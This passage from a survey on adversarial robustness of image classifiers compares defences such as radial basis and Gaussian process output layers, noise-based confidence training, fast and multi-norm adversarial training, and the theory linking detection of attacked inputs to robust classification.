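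Accuracy is the bigger obstacle. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that radial basis units are not invariant to any significant transformation of the input. Moving a handwritten digit one pixel to the side might turn 20 pixels white and 20 black, which is an L2 distance of 6.3. The network in the example above would lose confidence well before that distance, even though the digit is the same. A network that stays confident at 6.3 must have wider bumps, so it can also be confident about an adversarial example, which may be only 1 or 2 away. Pixel distance is a poor measure of whether two images show the same thing. Measuring distance between learned features would be the remedy, but when Goodfellow and colleagues trained deeper networks of this kind, every one that resisted attack had a high error rate on its own training data.

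### How much of this applies to attacks

The ReLU theorem concerns inputs that can grow without limit. Pixel values have a fixed range, and attacks stay close to real images, so the theorem doesn't predict what happens at a budget of 0.06. Hein and colleagues acknowledge that it does not directly apply to images. To see how much of the effect remains, they multiplied images of random noise by the smallest factor that gave 99.9% confidence, then brought the pixel values back into the valid range. For networks with ordinary training, between 98.7% and 99.9% of these images still had confidence above 95% on all four datasets.

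Classifiers can therefore assign high confidence to meaningless images inside the valid pixel range too, but these images are not near real photographs either. On CIFAR-10 the median scaling factor was 8.1, which pushes about 88% of the values in uniform noise to the maximum, so the typical result is a nearly white image with dark specks.

According to the linear argument, confidence in the wrong class should keep rising with the budget for attacks near real images. Jung, Lukasik and Keuper (2023) provide a large test of this in *Neural Architecture Design and Robustness*. They ran the gradient-sign attack on 6,466 network designs trained on CIFAR-10 without adversarial training, using budgets from 0.1/255 to 8/255, plus one of 255/255. As the budget grew, the average confidence in wrong predictions rose at first but then fell.

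This fall in confidence counts against the simplest version of the linear view. If the logits were linear everywhere, more of the same perturbation would always increase confidence. Confidence probably falls because the attack fixes its direction at the clean image, and a larger step moves the input into other linear regions, where that direction is no longer the best one for any wrong class. The average also covers a changing set of images, since some that are classified correctly at a small budget are misclassified at a larger one. At 255/255, the attack sets nearly every pixel value to 0 or 1 and leaves nothing of the original picture.

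The highest wrong-class confidence an attacker can reach cannot go down as the budget grows, so the fall doesn't mean that larger budgets are safer. PGD recomputes its direction at every step, so it can keep raising the confidence where the single-step attack's fixed direction no longer does.

The same dataset is also evidence that the type of unit doesn't explain everything. Jung and colleagues compared 408 designs with the same number of parameters, all made from the same few operations. The designs' average accuracy under attack ranged from 21% to 40%, depending on how the operations were connected.

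### Training for low confidence around noise

If images stay within a fixed range, training might be able to lower confidence throughout it without any change to the architecture. Hein and colleagues tried this with adversarial confidence enhanced training (ACET). Half of each training batch consists of ordinary images with ordinary labels. The other half consists of noise images $Z$, some with random pixel values and some made by scrambling the pixels of a training image, all then blurred and stretched to full contrast. The loss is

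$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[L(x,y)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{Z}\Big[\max_{\|u-Z\|_\infty\le 0.3}\;\max_k\,\log p_k(u)\Big]$$

For each noise image, ACET uses 40 steps of PGD to search for the nearby point where the network is most confident, and the second term penalises the confidence there. This term is lowest when all classes have equal probability. ACET resembles CCAT, except that it lowers confidence around noise instead of real images.

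Hein and colleagues also trained networks without the search, penalising confidence only on the noise images themselves. The table compares average confidence under two attacks. The first starts from noise and maximises confidence within a budget of 0.3. The second runs 80 steps of PGD from real test images, with a budget of 0.3 on MNIST and 0.1 on the other datasets. The last column gives the share of attacked test images that pass a threshold that accepts 95% of clean images.

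| Dataset | Training | Confidence, attack from noise | Confidence, attacked test images | Attacked test images that pass |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| MNIST | Ordinary | 1.000 | 0.999 | 99.2% |
| MNIST | Noise, no search | 0.102 | 0.987 | 95.3% |
| MNIST | ACET | 0.162 | 0.854 | 78.2% |
| SVHN | Ordinary | 1.000 | 1.000 | 100.0% |
| SVHN | Noise, no search | 0.946 | 0.995 | 99.4% |
| SVHN | ACET | 0.101 | 0.369 | 27.9% |
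| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 1.000 | 1.000 | 100.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Noise, no search | 0.985 | 1.000 | 100.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | ACET | 0.112 | 0.633 | 59.0% |

The results for ordinary training match the worked example. On CIFAR-10, a randomly chosen clean image had higher confidence than a randomly chosen attacked one only 3.4% of the time, so the attack had raised confidence well above its normal level. ACET raised the figure to 51.2%, which is still only about chance.

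Classifiers trained on noise without the search gave almost uniform predictions on that noise. But on SVHN and CIFAR-10, an attack starting from the noise still raised their confidence to nearly 100%. Goodfellow and colleagues had seen the same failure in a maxout network trained to reject Gaussian noise. A single gradient-sign step from the noise could still fool it.

ACET uses the same ReLU units and softmax as the ordinary networks, and its clean error is about the same. Its low confidence around noise therefore shows that these parts allow overconfidence within the range of real images but don't force it, and that ordinary training does nothing to prevent it. Outside that range, the theorem still holds and ACET changes little. Hein and colleagues could reach 99.9% confidence with ACET networks by scaling the input far enough, and on CIFAR-100 the median scaling factor was 9.9 for both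 kinds of training. After they returned the values to the valid range, 99.8% of the images kept high confidence with ordinary training and none did with ACET.

ACET also lowers confidence on only some real images. It cut the CIFAR-10 network's average confidence on SVHN house numbers from 0.80 to 0.26, but confidence stayed at 0.76 on CIFAR-100 photographs, which look much more like the training data. The reduction on attacked test images is more encouraging, since ACET never trained on any. But 59% of them still passed on CIFAR-10, and an 80-step attack may be too short to find the most confident errors. Stutz and colleagues found many more errors in CCAT, which also flattens the network's output, when they used backtracking and 1,000 iterations.

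### Radial basis units on top of a deep network

A less drastic way to use radial basis units is to let an ordinary network compute the features and use distance only in the last layer. LeNet-5, an early convolutional network for reading digits, did this, but later designs replaced its output layer with softmax, which is easier to train. Habib Zadeh, Hosseini and Sra (2018) revived the idea in *Deep-RBF Networks Revisited*. Their network computes features $h(x)$ and then one distance per class:

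$$d_k(x) = \big\|A_k^\top h(x) + b_k\big\|_p^p$$

The classifier picks the class with the smallest distance and rejects the input if even that distance exceeds a threshold. Training minimises

$$d_y(x) + \sum_{j\neq y}\max\big(0,\;\lambda - d_j(x)\big)$$

which pulls each image towards its own class and pushes it at least $\lambda$ away from the others. Working with the distances directly avoids a problem that had held back earlier attempts, because a bump such as $e^{-d}$ is almost flat far from its centre and gives training no slope to follow. On MNIST the network was 99.2% accurate without rejection, about the same as a softmax network with the same feature layers.

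Habib Zadeh and colleagues attacked each of the first 100 test images nine times, targeting a different wrong digit each time. The table shows how many of the nine attempts succeeded on average. The percentages are clean accuracy after rejection, so 95% means a stricter threshold than 98%.

| Network | One-step attack | Iterated attack |
|---|---:|---:|
| Softmax | 1.80 | 1.03 |
| Radial basis, 98% | 0.79 | 3.93 |
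| Radial basis, trained with noise, 98% | 0.48 | 0.76 |
| Radial basis, trained with noise, 95% | 0.15 | 0.03 |

Training with noise made a large difference to the radial basis network but did not help the softmax network. Without noise, the iterated attack succeeded almost four times as often against the radial basis network as against the softmax network. The successful changes to the input were also about three and a half times as large, so the success counts are hard to compare.

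An attack that looks for the smallest sufficient change gives a fairer comparison. Habib Zadeh and colleagues ran one with the L-BFGS optimiser and found that it could often produce the chosen digit even against their own method. For networks trained with noise, the average change at the 98% threshold had an L2 length of about 2.1 with softmax outputs and 3.2 with radial basis outputs. They also report that the altered images often began to resemble the target digit, and that some might fool a person. Such errors would be more acceptable, but they judged the resemblance by looking at examples, without asking people to label the images.

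They also report that, in the L-BFGS test, confidence was 850,000 times higher on clean images than on successful adversarial ones, compared with about twice as high for softmax. The first factor is so large because their confidence is exponential in distance. The adversarial images still passed the threshold. The softmax ratio mostly reflects where the attack stopped. An attack that ends as soon as the prediction changes leaves the winning class with a probability of about one half, which is about half the confidence on a clean image. Testing either network under a stronger attack would require letting the attack continue and maximise confidence in the wrong class.

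The theorem about radial basis networks doesn't cover this design. It guarantees low confidence far from the data in pixel space, but this design measures distance between features, which an ordinary ReLU network computes. Habib Zadeh and colleagues recognise that two images that look nothing alike can have similar features. An attacker can use the near-linear layers underneath to move an image's features into another class's cluster. The experiments all used MNIST, where features separate the classes unusually well, so it is unclear whether the approach would work on harder images.

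### Gaussian process output layers

In *Adversarial Examples, Uncertainty, and Transfer Testing Robustness in Gaussian Process Hybrid Deep Networks*, Bradshaw, Matthews and Ghahramani (2017) put a Gaussian process on top of a convolutional network. A Gaussian process starts with a probability distribution over possible functions and uses the training data to narrow it down. With a radial basis kernel, the data constrain the function only at nearby points, so further away the prediction returns to the initial distribution.

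The model has one such function for each class. For any set of function values, it gives a probability of 0.999 to the class with the highest value and divides the other 0.001 among the rest. It then averages these probabilities over all the values the functions might take. Near the training data, the same class almost always has the highest value, so it gets nearly all the probability. If there are ten classes, each has the highest value equally often far from the data and gets a probability of about 0.1.

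On MNIST, Bradshaw and colleagues tested the hybrid on gradient-sign examples made against a plain network. As the perturbation budget grew, the hybrid's predictions moved towards equal probabilities for all classes, as the theory suggests. The hybrid also did well under gradient-sign attacks aimed at itself, but they suspect this was partly because the attack failed, since a single step away from one cluster of features may not lead towards another.

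Bradshaw and colleagues then used the stronger Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest L2 perturbation that changes the answer. It succeeded on every image against the plain network and failed on 381 of 1,000 against the hybrid. On CIFAR-10 it failed on 207 of 1,000. These failures are weak evidence of robustness, because the attack has no fixed budget and a working search should always succeed. They used the default settings and warn that tuning might make the attack more effective. Where the attack succeeded on CIFAR-10, the hybrid needed perturbations only 0.07 longer on average, with pixel values from 0 to 1. They describe both CIFAR-10 models as very fragile under gradient-sign attacks, with the hybrid somewhat better.

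The hybrid helped most clearly on unfamiliar images that had not been attacked. On Semeion, another collection of handwritten digits, the plain MNIST network was 25% accurate, and the average logarithm of the probability it gave to the right digit was −9.6. An even split over ten digits would score −2.3. The hybrid was 32% accurate and scored −2.8, so it was wrong nearly as often but much less confident. Part of this gain comes from the hybrid's design, because the reserved 0.001 prevents it from scoring below −9.1 on any image.

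### Looking behind the softmax

Recent work on uncertainty keeps the network and asks whether softmax throws away something useful. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so their overall level has no effect on confidence. Akhavan Attar, Asadollahzadeh and colleagues (2026) try to recover that level in *Softmax Is Not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)*. Their measure is the negative free energy, a smooth version of the largest logit:

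$$-F(x) = \log\sum_k e^{f_k(x)}$$

They illustrate this with two CIFAR-100 images. The network classified one correctly with confidence 1.0 and misclassified the other with confidence 0.998, ranking the true class 27th. No practical confidence threshold would separate the two images, but their negative energies were 32.5 and 14.1. Across the CIFAR-100 test set, negative energy tended to be lower when the network ranked the true class lower.

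Akhavan Attar and colleagues use the measure in conformal prediction, which returns a set of classes instead of one and guarantees that the set contains the true class at a chosen rate. Taking the energy into account made the sets smaller without lowering that rate. With one standard method on CIFAR-100, the average set shrank from 8.2 classes to 6.2 at a rate of 95%. They also repeat the objection that temperature scaling can improve calibration on familiar data but doesn't address confident outputs on unfamiliar inputs.

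This comparison used ordinary images, and energy may not do as well against an attacker because it is computed from the same logits. In a ReLU network, those logits keep growing along most rays. If the largest logit slope along a ray is positive, the negative energy grows without limit, so a very distant input looks more familiar than any training image. An attacker who raises the logit of a wrong class also raises the negative energy.

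Other researchers replace the softmax probabilities altogether. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (Manchingal, 2025) proposes random-set neural networks, which assign belief to sets of classes, so a network can assign belief to "cat or dog" without dividing it between the two. Evidential networks serve a similar purpose by outputting a distribution over class probabilities. Both methods change how a network can represent uncertainty, but an attacker can still target the layers that compute the features.

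## The view that training should cover stronger and more varied attacks

Another approach is to change the attacks used in training rather than the labels or the architecture. Adversarial training shapes a network's output only at the points its training attack reaches. On this view, an MNIST network trained with an L∞ budget of 0.3 fails at 0.4 because its training included no perturbations that large, and including them would prevent the failure. Training can reach more points by searching the same budget more thoroughly, using a larger budget, or adding attacks in other norms.

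Most of the experiments behind this view measure accuracy, not confidence. Accuracy under attack still limits the number of confident errors, because if no allowed perturbation of an image can make the network misclassify it, none can cause a confident error. A network with 30% accuracy under a perfect attack makes confident errors on at most 70% of images, whatever the confidence threshold.

### Training with too weak a search

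PGD makes adversarial training slow because every step of the attack needs a gradient computation. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, tried to get the same robustness from the one-step gradient-sign attack. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 with an L∞ budget of 8/255, clipping any perturbation that exceeded the budget back to it. They then tested the networks at the same budget with 50 steps of PGD from ten random starts.

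| Training attack | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Training time |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| One step of 8/255 from the clean image | 85.2% | 0.0% | 12 min |
| One step of 10/255 from a random point | 83.8% | 46.1% | 12 min |
| One step of 16/255 from a random point | 86.1% | 0.0% | 12 min |
| Seven steps of PGD | 82.5% | 50.7% | 69 min |

Wong and colleagues called the complete failures "catastrophic overfitting". *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) stresses that the network overfits to the weak training attack, not to the training images. A collapsed network still resists the one-step attack on test images.

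The collapse is sudden. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, recorded one in which accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to zero within an epoch (one pass through the training data), while accuracy under the one-step attack jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. They traced it to the assumption behind the one-step attack, that the gradient at the clean image still points the right way at the edge of the budget. Their test of this assumption, gradient alignment, compares the gradient at an image with the gradient at a random point $x+\eta$ in the ball around it:

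$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y),\,\eta}\Big[\cos\big(\nabla_x L(x,y),\;\nabla_x L(x+\eta,y)\big)\Big]$$

The value is 1 if the loss is linear inside the ball and close to 0 if the two gradients are unrelated. It fell from 0.95 to 0.05 during the collapse. From then on, the single step landed on harmless points that the network classified easily, so the training loss did not reveal the problem.

A collapsed network can fail even against perturbations much smaller than those it was trained on. In *FrequencyLowCut Pooling*, Grabinski, Jung and colleagues (2022) trained one with the one-step attack at a budget of 8/255. It had 90.4% accuracy under that attack and 0% under AutoAttack at the same budget. AutoAttack reduced its accuracy to 53.1% with a budget of only 1/255.

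Random starting points help one-step training mainly by making the final perturbation shorter, because the attack's linear assumption holds better over short distances. Wong and colleagues had suggested that random starts help by making the training attacks more varied. Andriushchenko and Flammarion removed that variety from PGD training by pushing every perturbation out to a corner of the L∞ ball, and accuracy stayed the same (50.6% against 50.5%). One-step training with a step of 7/255 and no randomness also worked about as well at a test budget of 8/255, with 45.4% accuracy against 45.6% with random starts. Neither trick properly searches the perturbations that a large budget allows. With random starts, one-step training collapsed completely at 10/255, and two-step PGD also collapsed at larger budgets. Adding a penalty for low gradient alignment prevented the collapse even at 32/255, but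 made one-step training about three times slower.

Researchers still do not agree on why training moves into the collapsed state. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, saved the network's weights every 100 batches, together with a running average of them. Between two consecutive checkpoints, accuracy under PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. Pan then moved the weights in a straight line from the average to the collapsed checkpoint. The network lost 69–77% of its robustness, but the training loss stayed within 7.5% of its usual level and so did almost nothing to push the weights back.

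In Pan's account, one drift of this kind widens the gaps between logits without changing any answers. That would raise the network's confidence and flatten the gradients an attack needs, although Pan did not measure confidence on the errors. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead compares the collapse to a backdoor, where a network learns to respond to a planted pattern. Here the pattern would be the one-step perturbation. Both accounts could be true, since one describes how the weights move and the other describes what the network learns.

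The averaged weights stayed robust throughout, so Pan resets the network to these weights whenever its validation accuracy under PGD drops more than eight points below its best. Combined with a one-step method that also keeps clean and attacked logits close together, the reset gave 50.5% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, the same as multi-step training with averaged weights. None of the four runs with the reset collapsed, compared with half of the runs without it. But only one of the four needed the reset, and Pan notes that seeing no collapses in four runs is compatible with a true collapse rate as high as 53%.

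Catastrophic overfitting is good evidence for the coverage view, because a better search for attacks during training prevents it. Even with an adequate search, though, small networks like these still misclassify about half of the CIFAR-10 test images under attack. Training has covered such attacks at this budget, but on the training images, so the remaining failures involve generalisation to new images as well as to new attacks.

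*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) introduced the main public leaderboard for robustness, which ranks models by their accuracy under AutoAttack within fixed L∞ and L2 budgets. The paper analyses calibration separately. A high rank therefore doesn't show that a model resists larger budgets or is less confident when wrong. Fixed budgets can also be small. Wong and colleagues' 43% accuracy on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand classes, was measured under PGD with a budget of only 2/255.

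### Training at a larger budget

The obvious remedy for a network that fails at twice its training budget is to double that budget. Addepalli, Jain and colleagues (2022) tried this on CIFAR-10 with several existing methods in *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds*. One of these methods, friendly adversarial training, stops each training attack soon after it succeeds, and lets attacks run longer as training goes on. The figures are percentage accuracies under AutoAttack at 8/255 and under a 100-step gradient attack at 16/255.

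| Method | Training budget | Clean | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| PGD training | 8/255 | 81.1 | 48.6 | 15.8 |
| PGD training | 16/255 | 64.9 | 46.2 | 26.7 |
| Friendly training | 8/255 | 84.4 | 48.1 | 15.2 |
| Friendly training | 16/255 | 75.3 | 47.3 | 22.9 |
| TRADES | 8/255 | 80.5 | 49.4 | 19.3 |
| TRADES | 16/255 | 75.3 | 35.1 | 10.1 |

For PGD training, the larger budget raises accuracy at 16/255 by 11 points but lowers accuracy on clean images by 16 points. For TRADES, it lowers accuracy everywhere, even at the budget used in training, so training at a given budget does not guarantee robustness at that budget.

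This drawback comes partly from conflicting labels. When two images from different classes are less than $2\varepsilon$ apart, the balls around them overlap, and adversarial training pushes the classifier toward full confidence in both labels at any point in the overlap. When the images are less than $\varepsilon$ apart, each ball contains the other image, which can lower clean accuracy, as in Stutz and colleagues' two-input problem.

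On MNIST, such overlaps are rare even at a budget of 0.4, so this conflict is no reason to stop at 0.3. Addepalli and colleagues describe a conflict on CIFAR-10 that can occur without overlapping balls. At 16/255, an attack on a robust network can make a frog look partly like a deer, even if no photograph of a deer is within that budget, but the training label is still "frog".

Their remedy, oracle-aligned adversarial training, treats perturbations that change the picture's meaning differently from those that don't. The budget grows gradually to 16/255, and training is conventional up to 12/255. Beyond that, it alternates between two kinds of step. In one, the attack maximises the loss minus a measure of visual difference, so it looks for errors that leave the image looking the same, and the network learns to keep its clean prediction. In the other, an ordinary attack finds a perturbation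 $\hat\delta$ at a reference budget at least as large as the maximum, and clips it to the current budget to get $\tilde\delta$. The network then learns to match its output at $x+\tilde\delta$ to the mixture

$$\alpha\,p(x) + (1-\alpha)\,p(x+\hat\delta)$$

where $p$ is the vector of class probabilities. Suppose the network gives "frog" 0.9 and "deer" 0.05 on the clean image, and 0.3 and 0.6 on the strongly attacked one. With $\alpha = 0.75$, the target for the intermediate image is 0.75 for "frog" and about 0.19 for "deer". This is a softened label, although it moves probability towards a particular class, whereas CCAT spreads it evenly. Covering larger budgets without a heavy loss of accuracy thus seems to require part of the remedy that the label view proposes.

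On a small network, the method kept clean accuracy at 80.2% and raised accuracy under AutoAttack at 16/255 to 22.1%, compared with 19.5% for the best earlier method. On a larger network, accuracy rose from 56.2% to 58.0% at 8/255 and from 23.1% to 26.6% at 16/255. On the small network, plain PGD training at 16/255 still did better at that budget under the 100-step gradient attack, with 26.7% accuracy compared with 22.7%, but its clean accuracy was 15 points lower.

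Addepalli and colleagues give more weight to two gradient-free attacks at 16/255, because gradient attacks on robust networks can change what the image shows. The argument is reasonable, but accuracy would also be higher under the gradient-free attacks if they were worse at finding errors, and the researchers didn't have people relabel the attacked images to distinguish these explanations. They also report only accuracy in their comparisons, so it is unknown whether the softened targets made the remaining errors less confident.

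### Training on several norms together

A network can also train on L∞, L2 and L1 attacks together. *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* proposed two simple schemes, both of which run the attack in each norm independently. One trains on the result with the highest loss, and the other trains on all the results.

Maini, Wong and Kolter (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, combine the norms inside a single attack, multi-steepest descent. The method uses the fact that the best small step depends on how one measures its size. For a norm $p$ and step size $\alpha_p$, the steepest direction is

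$$v_p(\delta) = \underset{\|v\|_p\le\alpha_p}{\arg\max}\; v^\top\nabla L(x+\delta)$$

If the gradient over two pixels is $(3,-4)$ and the step size is 1, the best L∞ step is $(1,-1)$, which changes both pixels fully. The best L2 step is $(0.6,-0.8)$, in the direction of the gradient. The best L1 step is $(0,-1)$, which spends everything on the pixel with the larger slope. (In practice, Maini and colleagues spread the L1 step over several pixels to make it more efficient.) At each iteration, the attack tries all three steps from the current perturbation, projects each result onto the ball for its own norm, and keeps the one with the highest loss:

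$$\delta_p^{(t+1)} = \Pi_{p}\big(\delta^{(t)} + v_p(\delta^{(t)})\big),\qquad \delta^{(t+1)} = \underset{\delta_p^{(t+1)}}{\arg\max}\; L\big(x+\delta_p^{(t+1)}\big)$$

An attack can therefore start with an L∞ step, switch to L1 when that raises the loss more, and switch back later. On CIFAR-10, with budgets of 0.03 for L∞, 0.5 for L2 and 12 for L1, the accuracies in per cent were:

| Training | Clean | L∞ | L2 | L1 | Worst case per image |
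|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| L∞ only | 83.3 | 50.7 | 57.3 | 16.0 | 15.6 |
| Highest-loss attack of three | 81.0 | 44.9 | 61.7 | 39.4 | 34.9 |
| All three attacks | 84.6 | 42.5 | 65.0 | 54.0 | 40.6 |
| Multi-steepest descent | 81.1 | 48.0 | 64.3 | 53.0 | 47.0 |

Multi-steepest descent lowers L∞ accuracy by less than three points and triples worst-case accuracy. The drop is much larger on MNIST, where L∞ accuracy fell from 90.3% to 62.7% while worst-case accuracy rose from 3.7% to 58.4%. The simpler schemes reached only 42.1% and 34.9% worst-case accuracy on MNIST. Nearly all of the MNIST networks in the tuning runs kept more than 50% accuracy when Maini and colleagues used only gradient attacks. An attack that doesn't use gradients exposed most of the weakness, so training on more norms can also mask a network's gradients.

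In a small experiment on MNIST, Maini and colleagues left the L2 attack out of training. Accuracy under L2 PGD fell by only 2%, so robustness carried over to an unseen norm. But L2 is an easy case because it lies between L1 and L∞. The test also used only a gradient attack.

These results also cover only accuracy. In the thresholded CIFAR-10 comparison by Stutz and colleagues, multi-steepest descent was among the alternatives to CCAT whose worst-case errors on unseen attacks stayed above 93%.

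### Attacks left out of training

Training can't include every attack, and an attacker can choose one that was left out after the defence is in place. Advertisers, for example, change their advertisements to get past ad blockers trained on earlier ones. Supporters of wider coverage can reply that training doesn't need to include every attack. Training on some attacks may also make a classifier robust to similar ones, and those that still succeed may be too rare or too difficult to exploit to matter in practice.

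Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, tested how far robustness spreads using a hundred ImageNet classes. Their benchmark includes L1 perturbations, elastic warping, changes to the compressed JPEG version of an image, and attacks that optimise artificial fog, snow or striped noise. They score each attack $A$ over six strengths by comparing the network with the best that adversarial training against that same attack achieved:

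$$\mathrm{UAR}(A) = 100\times\frac{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\mathrm{Acc}(A,\varepsilon_k)}{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\mathrm{ATA}(A,\varepsilon_k)}$$

ATA is the accuracy of the specially trained network. A score of 50 means the tested network was half as accurate as the specially trained networks. The last column of the table gives the average score over the six unforeseen attacks.

| L∞ training budget | Clean accuracy | L∞ score | Unforeseen attacks |
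|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| 4/255 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| 8/255 | 79.8% | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| 16/255 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| 32/255 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |

Some L∞ training triples the score on attacks very different from L∞ attacks, which supports the reply. But raising the training budget beyond 8/255 makes the network worse against unforeseen attacks. Falling clean accuracy probably explains some of the decline but not all of it, since clean accuracy drops by 16% between 4/255 and 32/255 while the unforeseen score drops by 25%.

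The choice of norm mattered more than the number of norms. Training on L2 alone reached 50.7, while training on both L2 and L∞ reached 50.9 and took twice as much computation. AugMix, which mixes random alterations of each training image and involves no adversarial training, raised an ordinary network's score from 13.2 to 23.2 and slightly improved its clean accuracy.

*MultiRobustBench* (Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2023), a later benchmark, scores average and worst-case performance separately. It tested 16 defended CIFAR-10 networks against nine types of attack at 20 strengths each, again comparing each network with specialists. The best average score was 67.8, for a network trained on attacks in three norms with extra images. A network of the same design, trained only on L2 attacks but with a million synthetic images, scored 65.4. Three-norm training without extra images scored 63.5,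 so more images may help as much as more attacks.

The best worst-case score for any network was 3.3. If a specialist kept 60% accuracy under that network's worst attack, the network would keep about 2%, which is worse than random guessing. Attacks that shift or warp pixels were generally the hardest to resist. In further tests, adding training images and training for longer both raised the average score, but the worst-case score stayed about the same with more images and fell with longer training.

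Which of these scores matters depends on the attacker. The average applies to an attacker who picks an attack without testing it on the network, and wider coverage does help there. An attacker who can try all 180 attacks gets the worst case, so attacks outside the training set still matter. Both benchmarks count errors without using confidence, so a confidence threshold might catch some of these failures, but the scores don't show how many.

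Some robustness carries over to larger budgets in the same norm. The CIFAR-10 networks that Addepalli and colleagues trained at 8/255 kept between a third and two fifths of their accuracy under gradient attacks at 16/255. This decline is steep, but less sudden than the collapse on MNIST between 0.3 and 0.4. Rejection recovers little of the loss, and TRADES still has a thresholded error of 81.0% at a doubled budget. It is less clear how networks trained on large budgets perform beyond those budgets, because Addepalli and colleagues' main comparisons stop at 16/255, the largest budget they trained on.

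Training on stronger attacks also requires a correct label for every altered image. Images of noise or plain grey have no correct label, so training on them requires targets that give every class equal probability, as in ACET, and a rule for rejecting inputs.

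## The view that rejecting attacked inputs is nearly as hard as classifying them

CCAT and ACET use a threshold to reject strange inputs they can't handle, rather than trying to label every one correctly. Tramèr (2022), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proves that rejection is only slightly easier in one important sense, although noticing something wrong with an image seems easier than working out what it showed before the attack. A classifier that rejects or correctly labels attacked inputs up to some budget can be used to build another that labels them all correctly up to half that budget. The second classifier may be far too slow to run, and much of the disagreement is about how much that matters.

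### Risk with and without rejection

Tramèr calls a classifier with a rejection option a detector, and writes $f_{\text{det}}(x) = \bot$ when it rejects $x$. Its robust risk with detection at distance $\varepsilon$ is

$$R^{\varepsilon}_{\text{adv-det}}(f_{\text{det}}) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{d(x,\hat{x})\le\varepsilon}\mathbb{1}\big[f_{\text{det}}(x)\neq y \ \text{ or } \ f_{\text{det}}(\hat{x})\notin\{y,\bot\}\big]\Big]$$

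where $d$ measures distance. An image counts as a failure if the detector doesn't give the clean version its correct label, or if it accepts some allowed version and gives it a wrong one. Rejecting an attacked image costs nothing. Rejecting a clean image is an error, so a detector that refuses everything has a risk of 100%. For a classifier without a rejection option, the robust risk is the ordinary robust error. Subtracting either risk from 100% gives the robust accuracy, with or without detection.

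### From a detector to a classifier

Suppose a detector has clean error $\alpha$ and robust risk with detection $\beta$ at distance $\varepsilon$. Then, by Tramèr's first theorem, some classifier with no rejection option has clean error at most $\alpha$ and robust risk at most $\beta$ at distance $\varepsilon/2$.

The proof constructs this classifier from the detector. The classifier runs the detector on the input $\hat{x}$, which may be attacked, and returns the detector's label unless the detector rejects. If it rejects, the classifier searches all inputs within $\varepsilon/2$ of $\hat{x}$ for one that the detector accepts, and returns that input's label. If no such input exists, the classifier guesses.

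Suppose the detector is robust up to $\varepsilon$ on a clean image $x$ of a 3, and an attacker moves $x$ to $\hat{x}$, at most $\varepsilon/2$ away. If the detector accepts $\hat{x}$, it must label it a 3, because $\hat{x}$ is within $\varepsilon$ of $x$. If it rejects $\hat{x}$, the search is certain to find an accepted point, because $x$ itself is accepted and lies within $\varepsilon/2$ of $\hat{x}$. The search may stop at a different accepted point, but by the triangle inequality that point is at most $\varepsilon/2 + \varepsilon/2 = \varepsilon$ from $x$, so the detector labels it a 3 as well. The new classifier is therefore correct under perturbations of up to $\varepsilon/2$ on every image where the detector was robust up to $\varepsilon$.

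Tramèr compares this to decoding a message. Suppose a sender transmits each bit three times, so 000 and 111 are the only valid words. One or two flipped bits always give an invalid word, so the receiver can detect up to two errors. To correct errors, the receiver picks the nearest valid word, which is right only if at most one bit has flipped. Clean images correspond to the valid words and perturbations to the flipped bits.

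On MNIST, no classifier can be robust at an L∞ budget of 0.5 or more, because that budget is enough to turn any digit into the same uniform grey square. An ideal detector could reject the square and everything else between the digits, and so stay robust almost up to a budget of 1.

### From a classifier to a detector

The second theorem gives the reverse construction, from a classifier to a detector. If the classifier has robust risk $\beta$ at $\varepsilon/2$, the detector's clean error and its robust risk with detection at $\varepsilon$ are both at most $\beta$. The detector rejects an input if the classifier's answer changes anywhere within $\varepsilon/2$ of it.

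Suppose the classifier is robust on an image of a 3 up to $\varepsilon/2$, and an attacker moves the image by $\varepsilon$ to a point that the classifier calls an 8. The point halfway between the original and attacked images is within $\varepsilon/2$ of both, so the classifier calls it a 3. The classifier's answer therefore changes within $\varepsilon/2$ of the attacked image, and the detector rejects that image.

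Tramèr states this theorem for any distance, but the proof needs the halfway point to exist. If every two different images were exactly 1 apart, any accurate classifier would be robust at 1/2, and the detector built from it would never reject anything. Palumbo, Guo and colleagues (2023) build on the construction in *Two Heads are Better than One* and make a condition of this kind explicit. They require that an attacker be able to make every allowed change in equal smaller steps. The L∞, L2 and L1 norms all meet this condition.

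### What carries over

Both constructions leave the trained network unchanged and add a search when an input arrives, so they need no extra training data. Tramèr concludes that rejection and classification need the same amount of data, apart from the factor of two in the budget. Any limit on robustness that holds for all classifiers, however slow, therefore applies to detectors at twice the distance. (Tramèr writes half the distance, but the theorem gives twice.) One such limit is the conflict between L∞ and L1 robustness in the artificial task described earlier, which a rejection option can shift to larger budgets but can't remove.

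A classifier built from a fast detector can still be slow, because it has to search nearby images for one that the detector accepts. At a distance of 4/255, each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image can take up to nine settings, so checking every candidate could mean running the detector about $10^{2931}$ times. A gradient search is much faster but may miss the accepted inputs. Proofs that robust classifiers are hard to compute therefore do not show that robust detectors are hard to compute.

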